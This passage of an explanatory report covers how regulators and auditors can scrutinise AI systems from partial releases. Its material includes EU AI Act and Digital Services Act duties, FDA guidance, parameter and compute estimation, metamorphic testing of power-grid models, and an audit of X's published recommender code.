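The EU has postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Leaseurope, a leasing-industry trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The original deadline for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

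The hospital's model could fall into either group, because the Act lists emergency patient triage among the stand-alone uses and also covers medical devices that need outside certification. The amendment did not suspend the whole Act, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, says it rolled back nothing already in force.

### General-purpose models and the open-source exemption

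The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules would cover a large language model but not the hospital's network. They took effect on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act sets out the documentation that developers must keep and give to authorities on request. It covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the computing power used, and the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation. The annex doesn't require developers to hand over the weights, but the European Commission can separately request access to a model to evaluate it.

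Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also document their evaluation methods and results in detail. As with Annex IV, none of this has to be public. Developers must give a different set of information to companies that build products on their models.

A hybrid developer can keep its training data secret but must publish a summary of it. Under the Commission's template, the summary lists the main types of source, the large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. Publishing the validation set does not meet this requirement, because the summary must cover the data the model learned from.

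Wan and colleagues expected this duty to make companies more open about training data, which has been a weak area in every edition of their index. They note that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure from these developers. A voluntary code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed part of it.

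Developers of open-source models don't have to document their models for authorities or for companies that build on them. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it, so a release that withholds the weights doesn't qualify.

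Even under the exemption, developers who publish their weights must still publish the training summary and follow a copyright policy, and models that pose systemic risk are not exempt. But a developer can qualify without releasing its training data or the detailed account of it that the Open Source Initiative requires, so a model can count as open source under the exemption and still fail the Initiative's definition. Nobel and colleagues cite the Act as an example of lawmakers oversimplifying openness.

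### Online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is an EU law for online services, including social networks and marketplaces. It matters here because many platforms use AI models to choose which posts or products to recommend.

Article 27 requires a platform to explain publicly, in its terms and conditions, the "main parameters" of its recommender system. In this law, the phrase means the main criteria behind a recommendation, such as which accounts a person follows, not a model's learned weights. The platform must say which criteria matter most and why, and tell users about any options for changing them. The smallest companies are generally exempt.

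A hybrid release would not meet this duty by itself. Someone who learns that a recommendation model has 40 layers still doesn't know why a particular video appeared. A platform could comply by giving a clear explanation in ordinary language, without publishing its architecture or a validation set.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can require these companies to provide data and explain how their algorithms work and were tested. The disclosures can cover much more than a model's architecture and validation set, but they go to the regulator rather than the public.

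The same article also lets a national regulator approve researchers to receive non-public data for studies of serious risks to society, such as harm to public health or elections. The platform can ask for changes to a request if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets or create a security problem. Researchers who meet certain conditions can also get access to data that is already public on the platform. The article doesn't mention weights, so a researcher who wanted them would have to show that they count as data needed for the study.

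These powers can complement a partial release, and an audit of the recommendation code published by X makes use of the Act.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software in January 2025. FDA guidance makes recommendations and isn't legally binding. A company preparing an application should check whether a final version has replaced the draft.

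The draft recommends that companies describe the model's inputs, outputs, architecture and parameters to the FDA, and explain how they trained it. It also recommends that they describe where their data came from, how experts established the correct answers, and how well the data represent the patients who will use the device.

The word "validation" can cause confusion here because the FDA uses it for evidence that the finished device works as intended, and calls the examples developers use to choose between versions of a model "tuning data". If the hospital's 1,000 records were used for tuning, the hospital would also need results from separate test data, and should explain how it kept the test data apart from the development data.

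Most of an application stays confidential, but the FDA publishes summaries of many of the devices it authorises. The draft recommends that a public summary state that the device uses AI, name the type of model and describe the data used to develop and validate it. It also includes an example model card, a short document that tells users a model's purpose, performance and limitations. A hybrid release would disclose more, because a published summary can describe validation patients without including their records or the model's answers.

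## Reading the architecture

An auditor who has only the architecture can list a model's inputs and outputs, trace how its parts connect, count its parameters, and estimate the memory and computation it needs. The auditor can then compare the results with the developer's claims. Sometimes the architecture also guarantees a certain property, whatever the model's weights are.

### Inputs, outputs and connections

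In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur call an architecture without its weights the model "skeleton". The skeleton includes the network's design and how it interacts with other parts of the same system. Their example is a hiring tool that sorts each applicant into a job category and sends the application to that category's algorithm, which returns a score between 0 and 1. A cutoff then turns the score into a recommendation. An auditor who saw this skeleton would know to ask how often the tool puts people in the wrong category, since the wrong algorithm would then score them.

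Cen and Alur think the skeleton may be the easiest view of an AI system to interpret, and they point out that auditors can use it to catch false claims. If the hospital advertised that its risk model considers a patient's medical history, a reader could see that the architecture's only inputs are age, temperature and pulse. Either the advertisement would be wrong or the hospital would be using a different model from the one it published.

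The list of inputs should start with the raw data, before any preprocessing. Suppose the hospital fills in a missing temperature with the average for the patient's ward. The ward then affects some scores, even though it isn't one of the network's three inputs.

### Counting the parameters

Counting the hospital network's 21 parameters takes a minute. A language model has far more, but the arithmetic is not much harder, because a transformer consists of many layers of the same shape. It represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) breaks down the weights in one layer of width H:

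- The attention step, which lets tokens draw on information from other tokens, starts with three H × H grids of weights, or 3H² in total.
- Another H × H grid combines the results, adding H².
- A small "feed-forward" network expands each list to four times its length and shrinks it again. This takes two grids of 4H² weights each, or 8H².

Each layer of a standard transformer has about 12H² weights, where H is the layer's width. A model with 24 layers of width 1,024 therefore has about 302 million weights in its layers (24 × 12 × 1,024²).

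This count leaves out the biases and the embeddings, which are tables of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and each position in the text. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) gives a fuller formula:

P = 12h²L + 13hL + (v + s)h

Here h is the width, L the number of layers, v the vocabulary size and s the length in tokens of the longest text the model accepts. The 13hL term counts the biases and the numbers used in normalization, a step that keeps values within a steady range.

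The GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in May 2019 and BERT-large, a model for analysing text, both have 24 layers of width 1,024. The table gives the parameter counts of that GPT-2 model and of GBERT-large, a German version of BERT-large.

| Part | GPT-2, May 2019 release | GBERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the layers | 301,989,888 | 301,989,888 |
| Biases and normalization in the layers | 319,488 | 319,488 |
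| Vocabulary and position tables | 52,511,744 | 32,372,736 |
| Small parts outside the layers | 2,048 | 1,053,696 |
| Total | 354,823,168 | 335,735,808 |

The GBERT-large total exactly matches the figure in *GottBERT* (2020). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rounded total of 340 million parameters for the original BERT-large.

OpenAI first gave the size of one GPT-2 model as 345 million parameters and later corrected it to 355 million. Anyone with the configuration could have found the error by counting the parameters, without the weights. A match between this count and the developer's figure suggests that the description is right. If they differ, the developer may have miscounted, left out a component or described a different version.

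The formula assumes a standard design, so an auditor should check the configuration before using the formula. Software can also count the parameters. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that a configuration file and the model code are enough to build a working copy with random weights. The copy's answers are meaningless until someone trains it, but it has the right number of parameters, and an auditor can run tests on it.

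For language models, the total number of parameters usually matters more than the exact shape. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a transformer with 6 very wide layers predicted text almost as well as one of similar size with 48 narrower layers, with a difference in loss of under 3%. A developer who credits a model's success to an unusual number of layers should therefore have evidence for that claim.

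### Estimating memory and computation

An auditor can estimate memory by multiplying the number of parameters by the bytes used to store each one. The GPT-2 model above needs about 1.42 gigabytes at 4 bytes per parameter and 0.71 gigabytes at 2 bytes. A developer who claimed that it fits in half a gigabyte would have to be storing the weights at lower precision, and the auditor could ask whether the published score came from that compressed version.

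Hugging Face's *Model memory estimator* uses a model's configuration to calculate how much memory the model needs, without loading any weights. It estimated 413.18 megabytes for a small BERT model, which took 413.68 to load. Running a model can take up to 20% more memory than loading it, and training one with a common method takes about four times as much as loading it.

Computation is almost as simple to estimate. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass through a model with N weights in its layers takes about 2N operations. For the 24-layer transformer, that is 604 million. Comparing each token with others in a full 1,024-token text adds about 50 million. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Kaplan and colleagues therefore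 estimate training at 6N operations per token.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should include only these "active" parameters. Without a published architecture, outsiders have to guess this number. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* assumed 100 billion active parameters, whereas an earlier estimate assumed 175 billion. Publishing the architecture would have settled the number, but the two energy estimates differed mainly because they assumed different answer lengths.

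Readers can't calculate a model's total training compute from its architecture alone, because compute also depends on how much data the developer used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation C ≈ 6 · P · D for some large language models, where C is the total number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's example models, with 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train, while another, with 3.8 billion, took only 7.5 × 10²² because it was trained on far less text.

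If the developer publishes the total computation, a reader can rearrange the formula to estimate the size of the secret training data. Dividing 7.5 × 10²² by 6 × 3.8 billion gives about 3.3 trillion tokens. This figure counts repeated text each time it is used in training. Another model in the guidelines was trained on about 10 trillion tokens by this count, which came from 164 passes through the same 61 billion tokens. The estimate also depends on the developer's figure for computation, which the Commission allows to be off by 30%.

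### Properties that hold for every setting of the weights

The strongest finding an auditor can make from an architecture is that the model has a property for every possible setting of its weights, including the developer's secret ones.

The simplest case is a missing input. The hospital's network doesn't take a patient's postcode as an input, so whatever the values of its 21 parameters, two patients with the same age, temperature and pulse get the same score wherever they live.

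But other inputs may correlate with the missing one. Pregnancy usually raises the resting pulse, so the hospital's network could give pregnant patients higher scores on average even though pregnancy status isn't one of its inputs. An auditor can confirm from the architecture that the network doesn't use pregnancy status directly, but not that it treats pregnant and other patients alike.

An architecture can also guarantee that the order of a model's inputs does not affect its output. Suppose the hospital took five pulse readings and gave the network their average. Shuffling the readings would not change the average, so it would not change the score. Order also has no effect in any network that processes each item in the same way, without using its position, and then adds up the results.

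Small details in the code can break such a guarantee. Sadek and Yilmaz (2026), in *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation*, studied a layer in software that examines tissue slides. The software cuts each slide image into thousands of tiles, and the layer computes a weighted average over them. Slides have different numbers of tiles, so the software adds blank tiles to make the numbers equal. These blanks should not affect the result.

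Suppose a slide has two real tiles with values 2 and 6 and equal weights, so the correct average is 4. If a programmer sets the values of blank tiles to zero but still counts them, p blank tiles change the average to 8/(2 + p), so two blanks would cut it to 2. The correct code leaves blanks out of both the sum and the count. A diagram labelled "weighted average" would look the same for both versions, which is a good reason to publish the code.

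Sadek and Yilmaz proved that the correct version's output stays the same when the tiles are reordered or any number of blanks are added. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof covers any weighting method that considers each tile separately, and they connected it to working code for two input sizes. However, it assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, and it covers only one layer. An earlier layer that used the tiles' positions could still make the whole model depend on their order.

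Few developers supply such proofs, although tools for writing them are improving. *TorchLean* (2026), for example, is a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean.

### Testing with random weights

When nobody has proved that a property holds, an auditor can look for a counterexample. The auditor builds the model with random weights, gives it two inputs that should produce the same answer, and compares the outputs. One real difference shows that the architecture doesn't guarantee the property. Passing the test doesn't prove the guarantee, because other weights or inputs might violate the property.

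A counterexample disproves a guarantee about the architecture, but it doesn't show how the trained model behaves. Suppose the hospital claims that its network's design keeps every score between 0 and 1. Setting the final constant c to 2 and the other 20 numbers to 0 gives every patient a score of 2, so the claim is false. The trained network might still score every real patient between 0 and 1, but the hospital would need other evidence to show that.

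### The power-grid study

Peng and Nair (2026) used this approach in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* on models that help plan how electricity grids operate. Grid operators must decide how much power each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking physical limits. Conventional software can calculate this, and researchers train neural networks to approximate the answer faster.

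A file describing a grid includes many arbitrary choices, such as the order in which it lists the buses (the points where lines and equipment connect) and which end of each line it records first. None of them affects the electricity, so they shouldn't affect the model's answer.

Peng and Nair devised 13 changes to such files that leave the electrical problem the same. They ran each model on the original and the changed file, translated the second answer back into the original format, and compared the two. This method, called metamorphic testing, doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A model failed if any of four types of output differed by more than one millionth on average, in the model's own units. Peng and Nair also checked their implementation of the changes by running a sample of them through a conventional solver.

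Peng and Nair tested 17 configurations. Only two, Microsoft's GridSFM-Open and Argonne National Laboratory's LUMINA-2M, had trained weights, and the other 15 had random weights. One of those 15, GridFM, resembled part of a hybrid release because its architecture and preprocessing were public but they found no suitable trained weights. The other 14 were simplified versions of published designs, or controls built to isolate one design choice.

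All 17 configurations failed at least six of the 13 tests, and all of them failed on the same six changes. The last two columns of the table come from a separate comparison of the two trained models with random-weight copies of themselves.

| Change to the file | Did all 17 fail? | GridSFM-Open | LUMINA-2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| List generators, loads or similar devices in another order | No | Consistent | Consistent |
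| Renumber the buses | No | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Reorder the rows in a table of connections | No | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Swap the two ends of a line | No | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Swap the two ends of a transformer | No | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Measure voltage angles from a different bus | Yes | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Reorder unconnected grids and change their reference buses | Yes | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
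| Rescale a voltage label that the answer doesn't depend on | Yes | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Split a generator or load into two halves | Yes | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Replace a line with two equivalent parallel lines | No | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Add a second, unconnected grid | No | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Record a fixed load as a generator with negative output | Yes | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
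| Add a device that does nothing | Yes | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The strict threshold doesn't explain the result. Every configuration still failed at least six tests with a threshold ten times looser, and at least four with one a thousand times looser. The voltage-label test is more debatable, because it depends on how these files store voltages. Without it, every configuration still failed at least five tests at the original threshold.

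Peng and Nair needed only random weights to trace some failures to a particular part of the design. One control network, in which each bus exchanges information with its neighbours, passed both the test that renumbered the buses and the test that added an unconnected grid. When they added coordinates calculated from the shape of the whole grid, the network failed both. The signs of those coordinates are arbitrary and can change when the buses are renumbered. An auditor could find this flaw in a hybrid release without the trained weights.

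### How well random weights predicted the trained models

The separate comparison used five grids with 14 to 4,661 buses. For each of the two models, the trained version and the random-weight copies got the same overall result on all 13 tests. Training hadn't removed any of the inconsistencies found in the random copies.

But estimates from the random copies put the trained models' inconsistencies far too low. If we exclude the one test that both models passed easily, the trained version was more inconsistent than the random copy in 55 of 60 comparisons for GridSFM-Open and 50 of 58 for LUMINA-2M. The trained version's typical inconsistency was 7.5 times as large for GridSFM-Open and 6.2 times as large for LUMINA-2M. A network with random weights often gives nearly the same answer to every input, which can make it look more consistent than it is.

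Reordering rows in the file typically changed the generating cost implied by the trained GridSFM-Open's answer by 23.4% of the solver's cost. With random weights, the change was about 0.5%. The model's answers broke physical limits and no operator could have used them, so these changes aren't real financial losses. But an auditor with only random weights would have found the flaw without seeing how serious it was.

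### Defects in the preprocessing

Peng and Nair traced the first signs of GridSFM-Open's inconsistency to its preprocessing. When they shuffled the connection rows after preprocessing, the network's predictions didn't change. Its code and intermediate calculations pointed to four likely causes:

- The code summarized the grid using up to 64 "landmark" buses, which it chose partly by their number in the file.
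- An indexing bug made it count tables instead of connections when it combined lines and transformers.
- It recorded only the direction of some estimated power flows. When a flow was almost zero, rounding error could decide the direction.
- Its method for finding loops in the grid depended on the order of the rows.

In one case, replacing the affected intermediate values with correctly matched ones reduced the inconsistency caused by renumbering the buses from 30.5 to 0.00005 on the scale used for that check. Other inconsistencies remained, and Peng and Nair didn't test a repaired model. Since the trained weights may have adapted to the faulty inputs, the model might need more training after the code is fixed.

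A hybrid release that published the layers but not the preprocessing would have hidden all four problems. Readers would have seen that the layers handled reordered connections correctly and might reasonably have assumed that the whole model did too.

Peng and Nair also tried training four models on a mixture of original and changed files. Average error on the changed files fell for three of them, but all four remained far above the consistency threshold. The largest improvement, 87%, came mostly from a software mismatch, since training had used one program to calculate the grid coordinates and testing had used another. With the same weights and grids, switching programs raised the ordinary model's error from 0.0125 to 0.0885. An architecture description that omits such software details can therefore be seriously incomplete.

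The study included only two trained models, both from the same field, and used three starting scenarios for each grid, so the close agreement between trained and random versions might not hold elsewhere. Further training might also teach a model some of the missing consistency. Power grids are unusually well suited to this method because physics determines which changes should leave the answer the same, whereas rewording a question to a language model can subtly change its meaning.

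### What testing learned behaviour requires

Auditors can rarely tell from the architecture alone whether a system obeys a particular rule, which is partly why Cen and Alur want them to have at least query access.

Peng and Nair list what an auditor needs to test a trained model's consistency. The most important item is a way to run an identified version of the model, using either its weights or an online service. The auditor also needs clear labels and units for the outputs, and the exact preprocessing, including the order of the inputs, their units and the statistics used to rescale them. Developers who won't provide access could run the tests themselves and publish signed results.

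A hybrid release without query access lacks the most important item on the list but can provide almost everything else. The developer should describe the range of cases in the training data and explain whether each claimed property comes from the preprocessing, the architecture or the training. Running the architecture with random weights can help test a property that the architecture is supposed to guarantee, but not one that the model was supposed to learn.

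The list also includes a worked example, with one input file, the numbers that preprocessing turns it into, and the model's output. The input file and the preprocessed numbers are useful even without the weights. The hospital could publish one fictional patient's record along with the three numbers its network receives. Outsiders could run the record through their own copy of the preprocessing and compare their numbers with the published ones. A mismatch would reveal a mistake such as entering the temperature in Fahrenheit.

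## Auditing a partial code release at X

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed, but not the full-size trained models that rank them. Its releases are a good test of what auditors can learn when they have a system's design but not its weights. They don't test what a public validation set would add, because the only data X has supplied are demonstration posts and synthetic examples.

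### Two repositories

X keeps the code in two public GitHub repositories. The newer one contains a rewritten system, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

| Date | Repository | What the company published |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | twitter/the-algorithm | Code for much of the recommender, without the trained ranking model |
| September 2025 | twitter/the-algorithm | A rebuilt For You feed that can use labels from Grok, X's language model |
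| January 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | A rewritten system built around a transformer called Phoenix |
| 15 May 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | A small trained version of Phoenix and a program to run it |
| 13 August 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | Ranking weights, filters, training code and synthetic data |

In the README (the introductory file) of xai-org/x-algorithm, X (2026) explains how the newer system scores a post. Phoenix predicts how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system then combines the predictions:

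Final score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

The weights in this formula are "ranking weights", which X sets in a configuration file. They are separate from the numbers Phoenix learned in training. X could publish every ranking weight and still keep the model secret, which is roughly what it did in August.

The newer repository is closer to a hybrid release because it includes the layers of the ranking model, while the 2025 code only calls its ranking model, Navi, as an outside service.

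### What the small model can show

The small Phoenix model comes with trained weights, so outsiders can run it. X's main README lists it as having 2 layers and a width of 256, but the Phoenix README in the same official repository lists 4 layers and a width of 128.

The file sizes don't show which is right. The ranking model's tables for users, posts and authors have a million entries each and together take up 1.4 gigabytes. That is about the space needed to store either 128 numbers per entry at 4 bytes each or 256 numbers at 2 bytes each. A reader would have to check the configuration file inside the download.

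The supplied program picks 200 posts from about 537,000 sports posts and ranks them for an example user who has liked three posts. An auditor can use it to test X's claim that Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates. To do so, the auditor would score a post alone, score it again in a batch of 64, and compare the two scores. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter, suggests checking this part of the design but calls the model "a toy".

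The property comes from the architecture, so it should also hold in the production model if X uses the same design there. A post's place in the feed can still depend on other posts, because a later step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

The small model is much less useful for studying what the production model has learned. X trained both on the same kind of user data, but the production model is larger and keeps training, while the small one is a snapshot, so even if the small model favoured certain authors, the production model might not. Outsiders can't use the demonstration posts to measure even the small model's accuracy, because X didn't include what real users did when they saw them.

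### Working backwards from the feed

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the 2025 version of twitter/the-algorithm. They cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code directly, and that one examined news apps.

The repository has about 615,000 lines, and reading them all would still miss settings and models that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore began with the finished feed and traced its parts back to their sources, in five steps:

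1. List the components to inspect, using X's public statements about what is live or new. These statements guide the search but don't count as evidence.
2. Start with the code that assembles the feed, and follow its connections to each component on the list.
3. Check that the feed's code actually reaches the component, and set aside any code it doesn't reach.
4. Trace every signal the component uses until its source turns up in the repository or the trail leaves it.
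5. Give each component a class, and record every missing source as a "dead end".

The auditors used Claude models to help find definitions and trace references, then verified every claim about the code themselves. They tied each claim to one archived version of the repository so others can check the same lines.

The four classes describe how much of a component an outsider can inspect.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
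|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers scores for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III, interface only | That the code asks for something and what kind of answer it gets | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
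| IV, opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" content |

The reputation formula shows how much Class I offers. The formula multiplies the natural logarithm of an account's raw score by 5.21, adds 130, rounds the result and limits it to between 0 and 100. Anyone can calculate that a raw score of one billionth becomes 22, before a further adjustment for accounts that follow many more people than follow them.

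Class II is very broad. The hospital's network would belong there because its formula is public but its 21 learned numbers are not, and so would a component missing a single multiplier. A reader therefore can't tell from the class alone how serious a gap is.

### One reply's route to the feed

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes with a reply by someone who has a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of a subscription. The system is deciding whether to show the reply to a viewer who doesn't follow its author.

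A component called tweet-mixer finds the reply. It draws on about 35 sources of posts from outside the viewer's network, and settings that aren't in the code determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies (Class II). Several sources depend on external services (Class III). Rules fixed in the code then remove the reply if it is at least 48 hours old, a duplicate, or something the viewer has already seen (Class I).

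Next, the system attaches information to the reply, including the author's checkmark, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests, and Grok's labels if X has turned them on. All of this comes from services that X didn't publish (Class III).

Navi, the ranking model, then predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement (Class III). The code multiplies each probability by its ranking weight and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, so a total of 0.80 would fall to 0.45. Both factors default to 0.75, but X can run the system with other values (Class II).

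Four further filters, if X has turned them on, remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. An auditor can read the filters but cannot find out how Grok chose the labels. Finally, the system places the remaining posts among about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, whose positions are fixed in the code (Class I). One module, a video carousel, relies on a product whose code is missing altogether (Class IV).

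An auditor can describe almost the whole route, but can't predict how high the reply will rank or whether the viewer will see it.

### The 13 dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code that the feed reaches depends on something X left out.

| Component | What is missing | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Navi ranking model | The model, its input features and its learned weights | III |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model that is off by default | The model and the definitions of the engagement it predicts | III |
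| Scores for shared interests | The services that supply them and the setting that turns them on | III |
| Account reputation | Job settings and snapshots of the data | II |
| Grok's labelling system | Prompts, the model and the program that stores the labels | III |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | The full set of labels, including political ones | IV |
| Grok's topic categories | The ID numbers that link scores to topics | III |
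| Table of evergreen posts | The process that selects them | IV |
| Index of evergreen videos | The process that fills it | III |
| Gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | The system that assigns them | IV |
| Video carousel | All the code for the product behind it | IV |
| The 30 ranking weights | The values X uses | II |
| Switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen content and logging | Whether each is on | II |

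The ranking weights are the clearest example. The code lists 30 of them, all with a default value of 0. Those defaults would make the weighted sum zero for every post, so X can't be using them to rank the feed. For 22 of the weights, the permitted range is −10,000 to 10,000, so an auditor can't tell from the code whether X rewards or penalises the corresponding action. But the weight for reports can't be above zero, so the code does rule out a reward for posts that people are likely to report.

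The missing definitions for Grok's labels are harder to work around. The code receives labels such as "spam", "low quality" and "slop", but the release doesn't include the criteria for them. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, an AI agent from Meta, whose "safety blocklist" of web addresses included the *New York Times* and the BBC.

Grok also labels posts as politically left, right or neutral. A comment in the code states that the label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no published filter or ranking step that used it. But the system can record how many posts of each kind it showed a particular viewer. That logging is off by default, and outsiders can't tell whether X turned it on or what X did with the counts.

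The 2025 code includes extra ways to find "evergreen" posts, though these are also off by default. Posts older than 48 hours still can't enter the main ranking, but the rules for the video carousel are unknown. If X uses these channels, it gives some content extra chances to reach people without revealing how it chose that content.

### Code that no longer runs

The 2025 update rebuilt the For You feed but left three of its 2023 pipelines in the repository, though the new feed doesn't use them. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references in this old code to parameters that the current repository doesn't define.

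The July 2023 version includes the names and default values of all 36 of these settings, though a careless auditor would probably report them as additional secret settings. They include the 17 engagement weights of the old ranking model, filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, and a setting that helped verified authors reach people who didn't follow them. An auditor who missed the change could accuse X of running a filter that its new feed doesn't use.

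Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have made such mistakes themselves without their third step. In that step, though, they could follow only the connections in the published code, and X may run something different. An auditor also can't dismiss code just because it is old. One recommendation service from 2023 no longer supplies the main feed, but the published code for push notifications still calls it.

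### Does paying for a checkmark raise a post's rank?

At least in the code published in March 2023, X clearly favored authors who paid for a blue checkmark. The code multiplied the scores of their posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who didn't. If a viewer followed two authors, only one of whom had paid, and their posts each started with a score of 0.3, the paying author's post would rise to 1.2 while the other stayed at 0.3.

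Those multipliers are gone from the 2025 code. The author's checkmark is now one of the inputs to Navi. The checkmark could raise the post's score, lower it or make no difference, depending on Navi's secret weights.

The checkmark may also have an indirect effect, because verified accounts start with the maximum weight in the reputation calculation, and reputation is another input to the model. The old recommendation service that still supports notifications puts posts from blue-checkmark accounts first by default. This is much more direct evidence of favourable treatment, but for notifications rather than the For You feed.

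To settle the question, Bekavac and Mayer would ask X to score matched posts with the checkmark input turned on and off. If a post scored 0.30 without it and 0.33 with it, the checkmark would have raised the post's score by 10%. Auditors would need many such pairs, since the effect could vary between posts and viewers. They would also need the live settings for verified-first ordering and any settings that depend on whether the viewer subscribes.

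Whether X subscriptions buy extra reach could matter legally. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that if they do, X may have to label subscribers' posts as advertisements. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including the misleading design of the checkmark, but the decision didn't concern ranking.

The diagram in Phoenix's README lists the author's identity among the ranking model's inputs, but not the checkmark. The model could still learn to favour particular authors, including many who pay. The wider system also looks up each author's verification status, but X doesn't explain why in its May README.

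### What the August 2026 release added

Bekavac and Mayer published their audit in November 2026 but didn't examine the newer repository. They had started before it existed, and X's help pages still referred to the old one. By the time the audit came out, X had published ranking weights for the newer system.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists many of the values. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and sharing a copied link 20. Muting the author has a weight of −58.8, and reporting the post −234.

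X added a note the next day to correct readers who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The formula uses the probability that a particular viewer will take each action, not the number of actual likes and reports. X says the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth that of a like.

For example, suppose Phoenix gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it:

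| Predicted action | Probability | Ranking weight | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.0500 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 5 | 0.0500 |
| Report | 0.0001 | −234 | −0.0234 |
| Total | | | 0.0766 |

The chance of a report subtracts about half of what the chance of a like adds. Outsiders have to make up the probabilities to do this calculation, because the production model that predicts them is still secret.

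The release also revealed adjustments outside the model. The system multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. It halves the multiplier each time the same author appears again, down to a minimum of 0.25. Another mechanism can lift posts by little-known authors to around the 15th or 16th position, although some of its settings depend on which experiment a user is in. In May, X had written that it had removed every "hand-engineered feature" and most hand-written rules. That may be true of the inputs to Phoenix, but people at X still set several rules that affect the final order.

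*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, reports that X left out Phoenix's live weights and the prompts for Grox, the system that classifies posts. It also reports that X replaced several severity cutoffs with 9.99. An anonymous guide is weak evidence, but anyone can check its claims against the repository.

### X's promises and its critics

When Twitter released its code in 2023, Elon Musk, its owner, promised that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The company was more careful, writing that it aimed for the "highest possible degree of transparency" but had left out code that could endanger users' safety and privacy or help people abuse the platform.

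Critics quickly pointed out how much was missing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained that the code doesn't directly specify how to rank posts, because models learn that from users' behaviour. Twitter had released neither the models nor the data. Anil Dash, the head of the software company Glitch, was harsher in Fortune's *Elon Musk open source Twitter algorithm gets cheers jeers confusion* (2023), calling the release "a political declaration". But he thought code labels such as "author_is_elon", which had alarmed some readers, probably had a boring explanation.

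The company also failed to keep the code current. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, yet the first repository received only two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. In January 2026 he promised new releases every four weeks, with notes for developers, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The May README lists only one update, dated almost four months after the January release.

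The January code still lacked the ranking weights, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted. The institute also thought X was probably using a specialised model rather than the Grok model it had already released.

In July 2026 Musk went further, promising to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, cautioned that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The August release was an improvement, and X put it at 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*. But size is a poor measure of openness, and publishing the ranking weights probably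 mattered more.

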